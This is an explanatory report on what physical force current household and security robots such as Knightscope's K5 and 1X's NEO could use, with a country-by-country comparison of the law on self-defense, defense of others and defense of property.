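# How household and security robots should handle rules on force that differ between jurisdictions

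## What force can today's household and security robots use?

A household robot is one that people buy or lease for use in a private home. A security robot is one that a private owner or a security company uses to patrol, watch or guard a place. Some of these robots now have arms and hands, and many are heavy enough to obstruct a person. They could therefore use deliberate force, meaning physical force that a robot applies to a person on purpose, whether by blocking, pushing, holding or striking. The term excludes accidental contact, such as a robot rolling over someone's foot.

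The law on when people may use force to protect themselves, other people or their property differs between countries and between US states, and robot makers sell across those borders. The California company 1X planned to deliver its household robot NEO mainly in the United States in 2026 and in other markets from 2027 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). If a robot gripped a burglar's arm, the same grip might be lawful in one place and a crime in another. The urgency of this problem depends first on what the robots on sale can do to a person.

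### Robots on patrol

Most security robots are essentially cameras on wheels. The nonprofit news outlet Proof News found at least 21 US deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* (August 2026). Reporters built the list from news articles and inquiries to contract holders, so it probably misses robots on private sites that never made the news. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

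Knightscope's K5 is a little over five feet tall, weighs some 400 pounds, rolls on two wheels and has no limbs, according to Landymore in Futurism. It has 360-degree cameras and a two-way link for emergency calls, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*. The police department of Dublin, Ohio, stationed one in a parking garage in July 2025, making it a police robot with the same hardware as privately used units. Vugrincic (2026) reported in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that in nearly ten months it identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city ended the pilot on May 12, 2026, at a net cost of $67,548. The garage now has gate arms, which obstruct people and cars more than the robot did.

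Elsewhere, patrol robots did nothing more forceful to anyone than give an order. In Tempe, Arizona, a robot from the Oregon company Daxbot told a visitor, Adam Pioth, to leave. He stayed, outwitted it and posted the video. He told Proof News that the robots later stopped shouting at him and would only stop, look and roll slowly on. In Salem, Oregon, three Daxbots photographed badly parked cars and shared data with the police. At San Antonio's airport, a Knightscope robot on a one-month trial responded poorly to door alarms, and the airport decided not to lease it.

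New contracts have still grown larger. In the two arrangements described here, the robots watch and people carry out any physical intervention. In October 2026 the robotics company Asylon and the guarding company Securitas agreed to put 26 drones and four-legged robots at a US infrastructure operator's sites for five years. Koetsier (2026), in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*, described the machines as working alongside on-site and remote human teams. Knightscope, which has bought a guard company, says that in its service a human supervisor assesses risk and decides whether to escalate, while licensed guards and, above them, the police handle physical response.

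Some security robots have arms. In 2022, 1X, then called Halodi, agreed to supply the alarm company ADT with 140 of its Eve robots, wheeled humanoids that can open doors. The company was still marketing Eve for logistics and security work in mid-2025 (Segal 2025, *1X*). Its household model may also move into security work. In April 2026, 1X announced in *NEO Factory* (2026) that robots helping in its own plant would take on "facility security" within months. The same robot may then serve as a housekeeper or a guard, depending on its software and instructions.

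### Humanoids in the home

Humanoid robots remain rare, and many aren't used for work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025 but only the low thousands were doing work. Most of the others went to entertainment.

NEO, made by 1X, is the clearest example of a humanoid built for homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and customers reserved 10,000 in the first five days. As of April 2026, 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who test the robot at home, and was telling customers that some would wait beyond 2026. According to the specifications in 1X's *NEO*, the robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds. It can lift 154 pounds and carry 55, and each arm has a payload of 18 pounds. A soft polymer lattice covers the body.

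NEO is only partly autonomous. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) recounts that when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot, a remote worker in a virtual-reality headset steered it through the chores. The litigator Ian Stewart, writing in the insurance-claims trade publication CLM, puts NEO at roughly 60 to 70 percent autonomy, with a human operator supplying the rest. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) contrasts hands that can sense touch and regulate their force with autonomy that is not yet reliable enough for everyday chores. 1X's operators take over at times the owner schedules, and owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. Any given movement of a NEO's arm might therefore be controlled by the software, a 1X employee or the owner, which will matter when deciding who is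 responsible for it.

The chief executive of 1X says its NEO robot will not pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That would seem to rule out kitchen knives. The Robot Report noted that owners can mark rooms as no-go zones and have the system blur people's faces. The blurring protects privacy, but it could make it harder for a remote operator to tell an intruder from a relative.

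Figure 03, a heavier competitor to NEO from the US company Figure AI, weighs 61 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*. Figure AI says that nobody teleoperated the robot in its launch film, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes*. The company's chief executive conceded at the time that the robot was not ready for homes, and eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?* reported that it kept dropping laundry during a magazine's visit. Figure AI began testing it in homes in late 2025. Unitree, a Chinese maker, sells a cheaper competitor, the small R1 humanoid, from $4,900.

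Americans may soon see fewer cheap robots. On July 28, 2026, the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The restriction covers only new models, not robots that people already own or that the agency had already authorized (Quartz, 2026). Unitree launched in Europe six days before the listing, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*.

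### From recording to striking

A robot that meets an intruder could, in rough order of severity, record, warn, call for help, lock a door, stand in the way, push, hold, strike, or use a device mounted on its body.

Patrol robots already record, warn and call for help. NEO has cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker and a mobile connection, so it has the hardware to do the same. A robot that opens doors for guests could presumably also learn to turn a lock. None of these actions involves force against a person.

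Standing in the way is physically easy for both kinds of robot. A 400-pound K5 in a doorway is a serious obstacle, but most adults could shove a 66-pound NEO aside.

How hard a robot can push a person by moving into them depends on its mass and speed. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and walks at 1.4 meters per second, so it carries about 29 joules, roughly what a 3-kilogram weight gains in falling one meter. At its top running speed of 6.2 meters per second, it carries about 575 joules, twenty times as much and more than enough to knock an adult down. A K5 moving at NEO's walking pace would carry six times NEO's energy because it is six times as heavy.

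Holding a person is harder for NEO. Its fingers could close around a wrist, but an adult can pull with far more than 18 pounds of force, and 1X designs the joints so that outside pressure can move them. The robot might slow a thief down but could hardly detain one who was determined to leave. It might well detain a child or a frail person.

1X lists a top hand speed of 8 meters per second and a head injury criterion below 250. The criterion is a crash-test score based on how sharply a head accelerates in an impact, and US car rules allow up to 700 for an average-sized adult dummy. The low score suggests that a blow from the robot's soft body is unlikely to cause a severe head injury by itself. The score does not cover injuries from a resulting fall, such as when the robot knocks someone backward down a staircase.

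Neither 1X nor Knightscope advertises any of these uses of force. Even if the hardware is capable of them, the software might not attempt them, or might do them badly. But robots can also gain new abilities after they are sold. 1X says its newer AI model lets NEO turn any prompt into new actions without earlier examples to copy. If that's true, NEO might be able to carry out a command like "grab his arm" even though nobody ever trained it to restrain people.

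A few private products are designed to use force. The Texas company Campus Guardian Angel offers schools small drones that remote human pilots fly at an attacker. The drones carry a pepper irritant and can ram the attacker. In 2024 the Slovenian company OZ-IT advertised PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that fires paintballs at trespassers and was meant to work while its owner was away.

### People whom robots have hurt

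The best-known injury dates from 2016, when a Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping center rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company apologized for a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had veered to avoid the child and that he then ran backward into it. Nothing in the case, including 404 Media's reporting, suggests that anyone intended the contact.

In June 2026 a video showed a humanoid robot, apparently a Unitree G1, kicking a child in the chest. Ulanoff (2026) called the kick accidental in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*. It is unclear whether the robot was running a scripted routine or someone was steering it by remote control, which would matter in deciding who is to blame.

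A September 2026 clip, in which a humanoid fights back after a man pushes it in a store, looks more like self-defense. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* asked whether the clip was an advertisement or AI-generated. Until that is known, it is poor evidence that any robot has defended itself. None of the three episodes is a confirmed case of a robot deciding to use force on a person. The two involving children do show how easily a machine can injure someone small, and Stewart warns that home robots may be unable to tell a child from an adult reliably.

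### An intruder at 2 a.m.

A household robot somewhat more capable than those on sale might have to respond to a break-in at 2 a.m. A stranger has broken a door and is carrying a laptop toward a hallway where a resident stands. The robot can sound an alarm, block the hallway, grip the stranger's arm or strike. Its cameras show no weapon. It cannot tell whether the stranger has noticed the resident, or whether the stranger means to attack or is only looking for a way out.

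If a human housemate were in the robot's place, grabbing or hitting someone would normally be a crime unless the housemate had a **justification**, a legal ground that makes otherwise criminal or wrongful force lawful. The most familiar justification is self-defense, the use of force to protect oneself from an unlawful attack. Defense of others covers force used to protect another person, here the resident. The law also allows some force to protect property, such as the laptop, but usually less.

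Each justification has conditions. **Imminence** requires that the attack be under way or about to happen. The theft is under way, but an attack on the resident may never come. That could change if the stranger takes a few more steps down the hallway. **Necessity** requires that no milder means would have stopped the attack. If the alarm alone would have made the stranger run, the grip was unnecessary. Blocking the hallway is less mild than it seems if the hallway is the stranger's only way out, because it keeps a person who was about to leave inside the house.

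**Proportionality** requires that defensive force not cause harm out of balance with the harm threatened. Breaking someone's arm may be acceptable to stop a stabbing but far too harmful to stop the theft of a laptop. Most legal systems draw their sharpest line at **deadly force**, which is force likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. The test is the likely result rather than the weapon, so a push at the top of a staircase can qualify where a punch on a carpet would not.

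Because defenders sometimes make mistakes, particularly in the dark, many legal systems judge them by **reasonable belief**. This is a belief about the threat that an ordinary person in the same position could have held, even if it was wrong. A housemate who mistook the laptop's edge for a blade might still have a defense, but one who hit the stranger only out of dislike for burglars would not.

Some places add a **duty to retreat**, which requires a person who can safely withdraw to do so before using force, usually deadly force. The resident might have to step into a bedroom and shut the door. The castle doctrine relaxes such limits for people attacked in their own home, so the resident might not have to retreat.

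Using force can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt to a high standard, and a convicted defendant can go to prison. In a civil case, the injured person sues for money and, in the United States and England, only has to show that their account is more likely true than not. A defendant acquitted in a criminal court may therefore still have to pay damages. A stranger who left the house with a broken wrist could sue even if no prosecutor brought charges. If a robot had gripped the stranger's wrist, the claim might name the resident, the remote operator or the manufacturer.

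## How do the rules on defending people differ between countries?

In all eight legal systems compared here (Germany, France, England and Wales, Japan, China, India, Canada and the United States), a human housemate could lawfully use some force if the stranger in the hallway raised a fist at the resident. All eight let people defend others as well as themselves, provided the attack is unlawful and force is needed. *Homicide for the Sake of Honor* (Westen, 2026) gives the general English and American rule that people who did not start the fight may use force if they reasonably believe it is immediately necessary and proportional to the injury they face. Other countries, and today even England, depart from that rule in ways that can decide whether a defender goes to prison.

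In the United States, self-defense is mostly a matter of state law. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962, shaped many state statutes but has no legal force of its own. State rules can differ widely, as they do between Florida and New York. All these rules concern human defenders, and whether a robot can rely on them is a separate question. Homes and property have special rules.

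### How close the attack must be

Section 32 of the German Criminal Code covers defense against a "present unlawful attack", in the official translation that juris publishes. An attack can be present shortly before the first blow. Funk's *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn From Germany’s Value-Explicit Approach To Self-Defense* describes a 2017 case about a man who carried a handgun loaded with tear-gas cartridges when he went to complain about a stronger neighbor's music. The neighbor backed him up to the top of a staircase, and the man shot the neighbor in the abdomen from less than six feet away. The court held that an attack is already present if waiting would make the defense less effective or more dangerous. An attack that has ended no longer counts. Three men who injured a guest while throwing him out of a New Year's Eve party had no claim to self-defense, because he had stopped insulting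 people by then.

The French wording is stricter. Article 122-5 of the Penal Code, as quoted in a bill at the Assemblée nationale, requires the defender to act "dans le même temps" (at the same time) as the attack. Article 20 of China's Criminal Law covers attacks in progress, and article 36 of Japan's Penal Code covers imminent ones. English courts allow a defender to strike first. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held in *Beckford* (1988) that a person about to be attacked need not wait for the first blow.

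India and Canada have looser tests. India's Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced the colonial-era penal code in July 2024, covers private defense in sections 34 to 44. The right to defend the body begins as soon as an attempt or threat creates a reasonable fear of danger, but it does not apply if there is time to turn to the authorities. Section 34 of Canada's Criminal Code makes imminence one of several factors in judging whether the defender acted reasonably.

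The strictness of this test matters most to people who live with their attackers. In *Lavallee* (1990), before Canada adopted its present wording, its Supreme Court restored the acquittal of a woman whose abusive partner had threatened to kill her later, and who shot him in the back of the head as he left the room. But in 2003, according to Funk, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a woman who had shot her sleeping husband after more than a decade of violence could not claim self-defense, because he was not attacking her. The court considered a separate excuse for people in lasting danger, but thought she could have gone to the police or a shelter.

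### Weighing one harm against another

German law is unusual because it mostly does not compare the harm a defender does with the harm the attacker threatens. Funk traces this to the idea that "right need not yield to wrong". On the traditional German view, someone who attacks a person's rights also attacks the legal order, so the defender is protecting both. An attacker who could have stopped at any moment cannot complain that the defender was protecting something of little value. The force only had to be necessary, and a 1923 textbook accepted that an owner could shoot someone to keep a match. In 1920 Germany's highest court cleared a farmer who had shot and seriously injured a fleeing fruit thief, because he had no other way to get the fruit back.

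A German court today would decide the farmer's case differently. After the Second World War, courts and scholars developed "socio-ethical limits" on defensive force, which they mostly derive from the requirement in section 32 that the defense be "appropriate". Force is now unlawful when it is grossly out of proportion to the interest at stake. Defenders must also hold back, by retreating or even accepting a slight injury, when the attacker is a young child or is mentally ill. Similar restraint applies between close relatives and to people who provoked the attack, but none of these limits requires a defender to accept serious injury.

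The criminal law scholar Volker Erb objects to these limits, arguing that strict proportionality would hurt weaker people most because they are least able to defend themselves by mild means. Another objection is that Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids punishment without a prior statute, and judges who narrow a defense make conduct criminal that the written law seemed to allow. In support of the limits, a survey found that the German public neither knew of the old harsh rule nor agreed with it.

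Necessity also rules out much of the force that proportionality rules out elsewhere. The defender must choose the mildest means that would stop the attack without adding to their own risk. Funk gives the example of a trained boxer, who should not punch an attacker's head if a punch to the stomach would work as well. Someone with a gun should normally threaten to use it, then fire a warning shot, before shooting at anyone. But courts make allowances for the defender's situation. One court did not require a resident of a homeless shelter to brandish his kitchen knife or aim for the limbs first, because his attacker had repeatedly beaten him and was pressing his head against a window.

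The German code does weigh interests when the person harmed is not an attacker. Under section 34, someone who harms another person to escape a danger must be protecting an interest that substantially outweighs the one they damage. That test would apply to someone who shoves a bystander aside while fleeing a burning house.

In France, the legal defense fails under article 122-5 if the means used were out of proportion to the gravity of the attack, even when the injured person is the attacker. Boucard (2026), in *Proposition de loi (n° 691)*, a report to the National Assembly, describes a career soldier who shot an unarmed man twice in the thigh after the man punched him. The French courts held that the soldier's response was disproportionate. A German court would have asked whether a warning or a lesser blow would reliably have ended the attack. If not, it might well have acquitted him.

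American law mainly distinguishes deadly force from other force. The Model Penal Code allows deadly force only against a threat of death, serious bodily injury, kidnapping or rape. As Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) summarize in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, a person usually may not answer a punch or kick with lethal force. India also allows defensive killing only against a list of grave attacks, which includes acid attacks. China instead lists crimes during which killing or injuring the attacker does not count as excessive force: murder, robbery, rape, kidnapping and other violent crimes that seriously endanger personal safety.

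When mild defensive force causes a severe injury, its legality depends on whether courts judge the act or the outcome. In 1969, Japan's Supreme Court considered the case of a man who pushed an attacker who was twisting his fingers. The push was to the chest, and the attacker fell and hit his head on a car bumper. The court held that if the push was an appropriate means of defense, an unexpectedly severe injury did not make it unlawful. The French statute also refers to the means the defender used. The distinction matters to robot designers because they can limit the force of a robot's push but can't control how the person lands.

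### Retreat

Giffords' *Stand Your Ground Laws* counts 38 US states that impose no duty to retreat before using deadly force in public. Thirty removed the duty by statute and eight, including California and Virginia, mainly through court decisions. That leaves 12 states, including New York. Other counts differ because some states are hard to classify. Rockefeller Institute's *Stand-Your-Ground, the Castle Doctrine, and Public Safety* says about a third of states keep the principle of safe retreat, which would be 16 or 17. Pennsylvania, one of the 38, lifts the duty in public only if the attacker displays or uses a weapon. Wisconsin, one of the 12, has no fixed duty but lets juries consider whether the defender could have retreated.

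Florida and New York differ on whether people must retreat before using deadly force. In Florida, someone who reasonably fears death or great bodily harm may stand their ground and use deadly force if they have a right to be where they are and are not committing a crime. New York requires people to leave first if they know they can do so in complete safety, unless they are at home.

Westen argues that stand-your-ground laws, like nineteenth-century dueling, protect the pride of people who could have walked away unharmed. The best answer, which is close to the German slogan, is that if people must flee whenever they safely can, a violent person can drive them out of any place they are entitled to be. The evidence on deaths favors Westen's side. Giffords, which campaigns against these laws, cites research linking them to an 8 percent rise in homicides nationally and a 32 percent rise in the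 firearm homicide rate in Florida.

Westen notes that English and American law generally let a person who did not start the fight use non-lethal force without retreating first, which is the most important point for today's robots. If a housemate only grips an attacker's wrist, it makes little difference whether the house is in Florida or New York. In 2024, however, Minnesota's Supreme Court extended the duty to retreat to people who threaten an attacker with a deadly weapon, even if they never use it.

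Other countries rarely impose a fixed duty to retreat. In England, under section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, a chance to retreat is only one factor in deciding whether the force was reasonable. Canadian courts also consider whether the defender had other ways to respond. Germany generally does not require retreat, except in the cases above involving innocent attackers, relatives and provocation. Japan and France have no general duty to flee either, although an easy escape can count against the claim that force was necessary. India's Supreme Court held in 2010 that the law does not expect citizens to behave like cowards when attacked. Chinese official guidance from 2020 resembles the German exception for innocent attackers. It says that defenders who know an attacker is a child or mentally ill should first try to avoid or stop the attack in other ways, unless the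 attack seriously endangers someone's safety.

### Honest mistakes

England is the most forgiving of honest mistakes. Section 76 requires the court to judge the force by the facts as the defender believed them. A genuine belief counts even if it was wrong and unreasonable, unless the defender formed it because they had got drunk or taken drugs. An unreasonable belief is still harder to prove, because a jury may doubt that the defender really held it. The amount of force must also have been reasonable on the facts as the defender believed them. According to the official notes on Section 76, the test comes from earlier case law.

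Florida, New York and Canada require reasonable grounds for the belief. Under the Model Penal Code, an honest belief is a defense to a crime of intent, but a defender who formed it recklessly or negligently can still be guilty of a crime that requires only recklessness or negligence. According to Funk's comparative table, even a reasonable mistake rules out self-defense in the United States. This conflicts with Westen, with Zhu and colleagues, and with the wording of the Florida and New York statutes, which all accept a reasonable belief.

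In Germany, the facts that justify self-defense must actually exist, so someone who hits a person they mistook for an attacker has acted unlawfully. But under the prevailing view, the mistaken defender lacks the guilt needed for an intentional crime, so courts can punish only negligence. Japanese courts reach a similar result. In India, a defender must have acted in good faith, which the code defines as acting with due care and attention. French courts require a real attack, according to Boucard, though some have accepted self-defense when appearances would have misled anyone.

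Funk criticizes the English rule as an abrupt change made without proper debate. German scholars who reject it argue that a rule that depends on what a resident believed gives no protection to an innocent visitor whom the resident mistakes for a burglar. The English rule spares frightened people a criminal record, but it leaves more of the risk of their mistakes with the people they hit.

### Going too far

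Countries differ in how they treat a defender who faces a real attack but uses too much force. Under section 33 of the German criminal code, someone who exceeds the limits out of "confusion, fear or fright" is not punished. The section does not cover anger, and it does not apply if there was no attack. In Japan, a court may reduce or waive the sentence in such cases.

In China the defender is criminally liable only if the force clearly exceeded what was necessary and also caused serious harm, and even then the court must reduce or waive the punishment. The 2020 guidance defines serious harm as serious injury or death. Since January 2026, China's law on minor public-order offenses has had a similar rule for force that falls below the level of a crime. Prosecutors sometimes find it hard to decide whether force was excessive. In Fuzhou in 2018, Zhao Yu heard a neighbor's cries, pulled a man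 off her and seriously injured him with a kick to the abdomen. The police detained Zhao. Prosecutors first dropped the case while calling his force excessive, then decided in 2019 that he had acted lawfully.

English and Canadian law mostly treat self-defense as either a complete defense or none at all. A person who kills with excessive force in self-defense is guilty of murder unless a partial defense applies, as the House of Lords confirmed for Britain in *Clegg* (1995). India reduces murder to a lesser homicide offense if the defender exceeded the right of defense in good faith, without premeditation or intending more harm than necessary. Some American states, such as California, reduce murder to manslaughter if the killer honestly but unreasonably believed deadly force was necessary. In France, disproportionate force rules out the defense, although judges can consider the circumstances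 at sentencing.

### Who must prove what

In England, Canada and Japan, once some evidence points to self-defense, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. American states now do the same. Ohio, the last to make defendants prove self-defense, stopped in 2019. Florida goes further by offering immunity from trial. A defendant can ask for a pretrial hearing, where the prosecution must rebut the claim by clear and convincing evidence. Wyoming also has an immunity law. In *Laramie case sparks debate over reasonable use of force*, Shimizu Harris (2026) reported on a Wyoming woman who faces charges for drawing a gun on a man who had pushed her to the ground, and whose attorney is asking for immunity. States also adjust the burden for particular conduct. In 2026 Alabama's legislature created a presumption against defenders who hide or dispose of their weapon, according to Giffords'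 *Stand Your Ground in Alabama*.

Boucard writes that French defendants must normally prove that they acted in self-defense, although article 122-6 reverses the burden in two situations, including a night-time break-in. Indian defendants also carry the burden, but they only have to show that their account is more likely true than not. German courts resolve lasting doubts about the facts in the defendant's favor, including facts that would justify the force, so Funk's description of a German standard similar to India's seems to be wrong, or at least misleading.

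The table leaves out the special rules for homes. "Mistake" refers to an honest but unreasonable belief that someone is attacking.

| | Timing of attack | Limit on harm | Retreat | Mistake | Excessive force | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Present | No gross disproportion | Only in special cases | Negligence at most | No penalty if due to confusion, fear or fright | Prosecution |
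| France | Simultaneous | Means proportionate to attack | No general duty | Defense usually fails | Defense fails | Defendant, with exceptions |
| England and Wales | Imminent | Not disproportionate | A factor | Defense available | Defense fails | Prosecution |
| Japan | Imminent | Appropriate means | No general duty | Negligence at most | Sentence may fall or be waived | Prosecution |
| China | In progress | No clear excess causing serious harm | Only in special cases | Negligence at most | Sentence must fall or be waived | Prosecution must prove guilt |
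| India | Reasonable fear from attempt or threat | No more than necessary; killing only for listed attacks | No general duty | Defense fails without due care | Murder may become lesser homicide | Defendant |
| Canada | A factor | A factor | A factor | Defense fails | Defense fails | Prosecution |
| Model Penal Code | Force immediately necessary | Deadly force only for grave threats | Before deadly force | Liable for reckless or negligent crimes | Same as for mistake | Prosecution |
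| Florida | Imminent | Deadly force only for grave threats | None | Defense fails | Defense fails | Prosecution |
| New York | Imminent | Deadly force only for grave threats | Before deadly force | Defense fails | Defense fails | Prosecution |

### Defending someone else

The statutes of all eight countries treat defense of others much like self-defense, and section 76 in England defines self-defense to include it. These rules are hard to apply because a helper often arrives late and does not know who started the fight.

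Under an older common-law rule, a person could use force to defend someone only if the person being defended had the right to use force, even if it looked as though they did. In *People v. Young* (1962), a man in New York went to the aid of a teenager who was struggling with two men. The two men were plainclothes detectives making a lawful arrest. New York's highest court upheld the man's assault conviction because the teenager had no right to resist. The rule protects police officers and others who use force lawfully, and it discourages strangers from joining fights they do not understand, but it also punishes people who acted as most of us would want them to.

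New York soon replaced the rule by statute, and most American states now protect a helper who reasonably believes that the other person is under unlawful attack. Under section 3.05 of the Model Penal Code, whether a helper may use force depends on whether the person in danger would have been entitled to use it if the facts were as the helper believed. A helper who knows that the other person could escape in complete safety must try to get them to leave before using deadly force, though not if they are in their own home or workplace.

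In *Williams* (1983), an English court faced almost the same facts as in *Young*. Williams saw a man knock a youth to the ground and hold him, and punched the man. The man had seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to detain him. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction because the jury should have judged him on the facts as he honestly believed them to be.

Japan's best-known case of this kind had an outcome between those two. A British karate expert saw a man with a drunken woman who had fallen down, and thought he was assaulting her. When the karate expert stepped in, the man raised his fists, apparently to protect himself. The karate expert kicked him in the head, and the man later died. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for causing death by injury, because the kick would have been excessive even if the man had been attacking. The sentence was reduced and suspended.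 This case is the closest to the problem a robot would face in the hallway, because the helper and the supposed attacker could each read the other's posture as a threat.

### Duties to help

In France, article 223-6 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to prevent a serious crime or a physical assault when they could do so by acting at once, without risk to themselves or others. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros, or seven years and 100,000 euros if the victim is under 15. The same article covers people who leave someone in danger without helping them or calling for help.

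In France, a person may be punishable for failing to help an assault victim but, after stepping in, may have to prove that the force they used was justified. In the parliamentary question *légitime défense*, Grouard complained that people who help assault victims do not benefit from the presumptions in article 122-6. The Justice Ministry replied in 2015 that ordinary self-defense law protects them, but confirmed that the accused must in principle prove self-defense.

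Germany's section 323c is milder, with a maximum of one year in prison. It requires people to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, particularly when helping would not put them in substantial danger. German courts treat a violent crime against someone as such an emergency. The section also penalizes people who obstruct a helper, which could matter if a person or robot blocks a helper in a hallway.

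English and most American law impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. An adult who could save a drowning child by reaching out a hand usually commits no crime by walking on. A duty can arise from a relationship or earlier conduct, for example if the adult is the child's parent, created the danger or has begun to care for the victim. A contract can also create a duty, so a paid guard may have to act where a passerby need not. A few places in the common-law world go further. Vermont fines people up to $100 for failing to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger, and Quebec's human rights charter requires people to help those whose lives are in peril.

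Even in France and Germany, someone who cannot safely confront an attacker can usually satisfy the duty to help by calling the police.

### The raised fist

The stranger has now raised a fist at the resident, and the housemate grabs the stranger's forearm. This is probably lawful in all eight countries. The attack is about to happen, the response is mild, and the housemate does not have to retreat first because the force is not deadly. Even in France, the strictest of the eight, a court would have little reason to call a grip disproportionate to a punch.

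The answers start to differ if the housemate stabs the stranger in the arm with a kitchen knife. A French court would probably reject the defense, as in the soldier's case. Many American juries would too, since a punch from one unarmed man does not usually threaten death or serious injury, though the break-in could change that. In Germany the housemate might be acquitted if a warning, a grip or a shove would not reliably have stopped the blow. Even if it found the stabbing excessive, a Japanese court could waive the penalty, and a German court would have to if the housemate had acted out of fear.

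The countries' rules also differ if the stranger was only shielding his eyes from a flashlight and the housemate mistook this for an attack. If any sensible person would have made the same mistake, most of these systems would not convict the housemate of an intentional crime. If the mistake was careless, England could still acquit, while Canada, Florida and New York would reject the defense. Germany and Japan could convict only for negligence. The housemate's movements would be the same in each country, so a rule set that covered only movements, and not the grounds for the housemate's belief, could not reproduce these differences.

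If the housemate stayed in the bedroom and did nothing, an English or American court would normally find no crime unless the housemate owed the resident a special duty. A French or German prosecutor might at least ask why nobody had called the police.

If the stranger lowers his fist and runs for the door, the right to defend the resident ends in almost every jurisdiction, unless there is reason to expect another attack. A housemate who keeps holding the stranger's arm then needs another legal ground, such as a power of arrest or the right to recover the laptop.

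## How do the rules on defending homes and property differ?

A stranger who runs for the door with a laptop no longer threatens anyone, but the theft is still going on. All eight legal systems already compared, and Italy's, let the owner use some force to stop it. They differ on how much harm the owner may do to save an object, and on whether the owner may do more harm because the thief is in their home. They also set different conditions for holding a suspect until the police arrive, the task owners would most often want a security robot to perform.

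### Force to protect property

Section 3.06 of the Model Penal Code lets people use force they believe is immediately necessary to stop a trespass or theft. They can also use it to take back something they were wrongly deprived of, either at once or in a chase that starts at once. They can do so later if they believe the person holding it has no claim of right to it. They must first ask the person to stop, unless asking would be useless or dangerous, or substantial damage would happen in the meantime. They may not throw out a trespasser if they know this would put the trespasser in substantial danger of serious injury, for example by pushing a drunk man into a blizzard.

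The code allows deadly force against a burglar or thief only if the criminal has used or threatened deadly force, or if milder force would put someone present in substantial danger of serious injury. Stopping the theft of a laptop is never enough by itself. The main exception is that an occupant may use deadly force against someone trying to take over the dwelling without any claim to it.

Many states have similar rules. Maine Legislature's *Use of force in property offenses* and Counsel Stack's *Colorado Statutes* (2026) both limit owners to nondeadly force against theft unless they have another ground, such as self-defense. New Jersey's statute, as published by FindLaw, also requires a request to stop. Nondeadly force can still be rough. In an example from the textbook chapter *Other use of force defenses*, a woman probably acts reasonably when she tackles her stepbrother to stop him from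 scratching her new car with a key.

Texas goes much further. Section 9.41 of the Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* allows force against theft and trespass on roughly the usual terms, but section 9.42 allows deadly force to protect property alone. The owner must reasonably believe that deadly force is immediately necessary to prevent arson, burglary, robbery, or night-time theft or vandalism. The owner may also use deadly force against someone fleeing with the property right after a burglary, robbery or night-time theft. In every case, the owner must reasonably believe either that nothing else would save the property or that non-deadly force would expose someone to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. In 2025, the state legislator Spiller proposed in *H.B. No. 3553* to allow deadly force against daytime theft and vandalism too, but the code still allows it against those crimes only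 at night.

Texans can protect other people's property on the same terms. In 2007 Joe Horn, a retiree in Pasadena, Texas, told an emergency operator he was going to shoot two men burgling his neighbor's house. The operator urged him to stay inside. Horn went out and killed both men, and a grand jury declined to indict him. Horn also said he had feared for his life, so it is unclear how much the property rule mattered.

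The Texas rule is close to the German rule of 1920, when the courts cleared the farmer who shot a fruit thief. According to Funk, the judges reasoned that a contrary ruling would ban all deadly force in defense of property, which they thought so obviously unacceptable that they did not discuss it. Most US states now accept such a ban. The best argument for the Texas rule is that an owner who lets a thief go may never recover the property. But a court can order a thief to pay for a laptop, and nobody can undo a mistaken shooting.

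German self-defense law has no separate provision for property. Section 32 covers attacks on any legally protected interest, and a theft remains a present attack while the thief is carrying off the goods. An owner may therefore punch a thief if nothing milder would reliably stop him. The ban on grossly disproportionate force now restricts deadly force, although scholars disagree about whether an owner may ever kill to save valuable property. In 2014 a court in Stade convicted a pensioner of manslaughter for shooting a 16-year-old who was fleeing after a robbery at the pensioner's home, and gave him a suspended sentence of nine months.

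France has a stricter test for protecting property than for protecting people. Under article 122-5, the force must be strictly necessary to interrupt the offense, and the means must be proportionate to its seriousness. Service Public's *What is self-defense?*, the government's guidance, adds that defending property never justifies intentional killing. But if a thief attacks the owner, the looser rule on defending people applies, as the government confirmed in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

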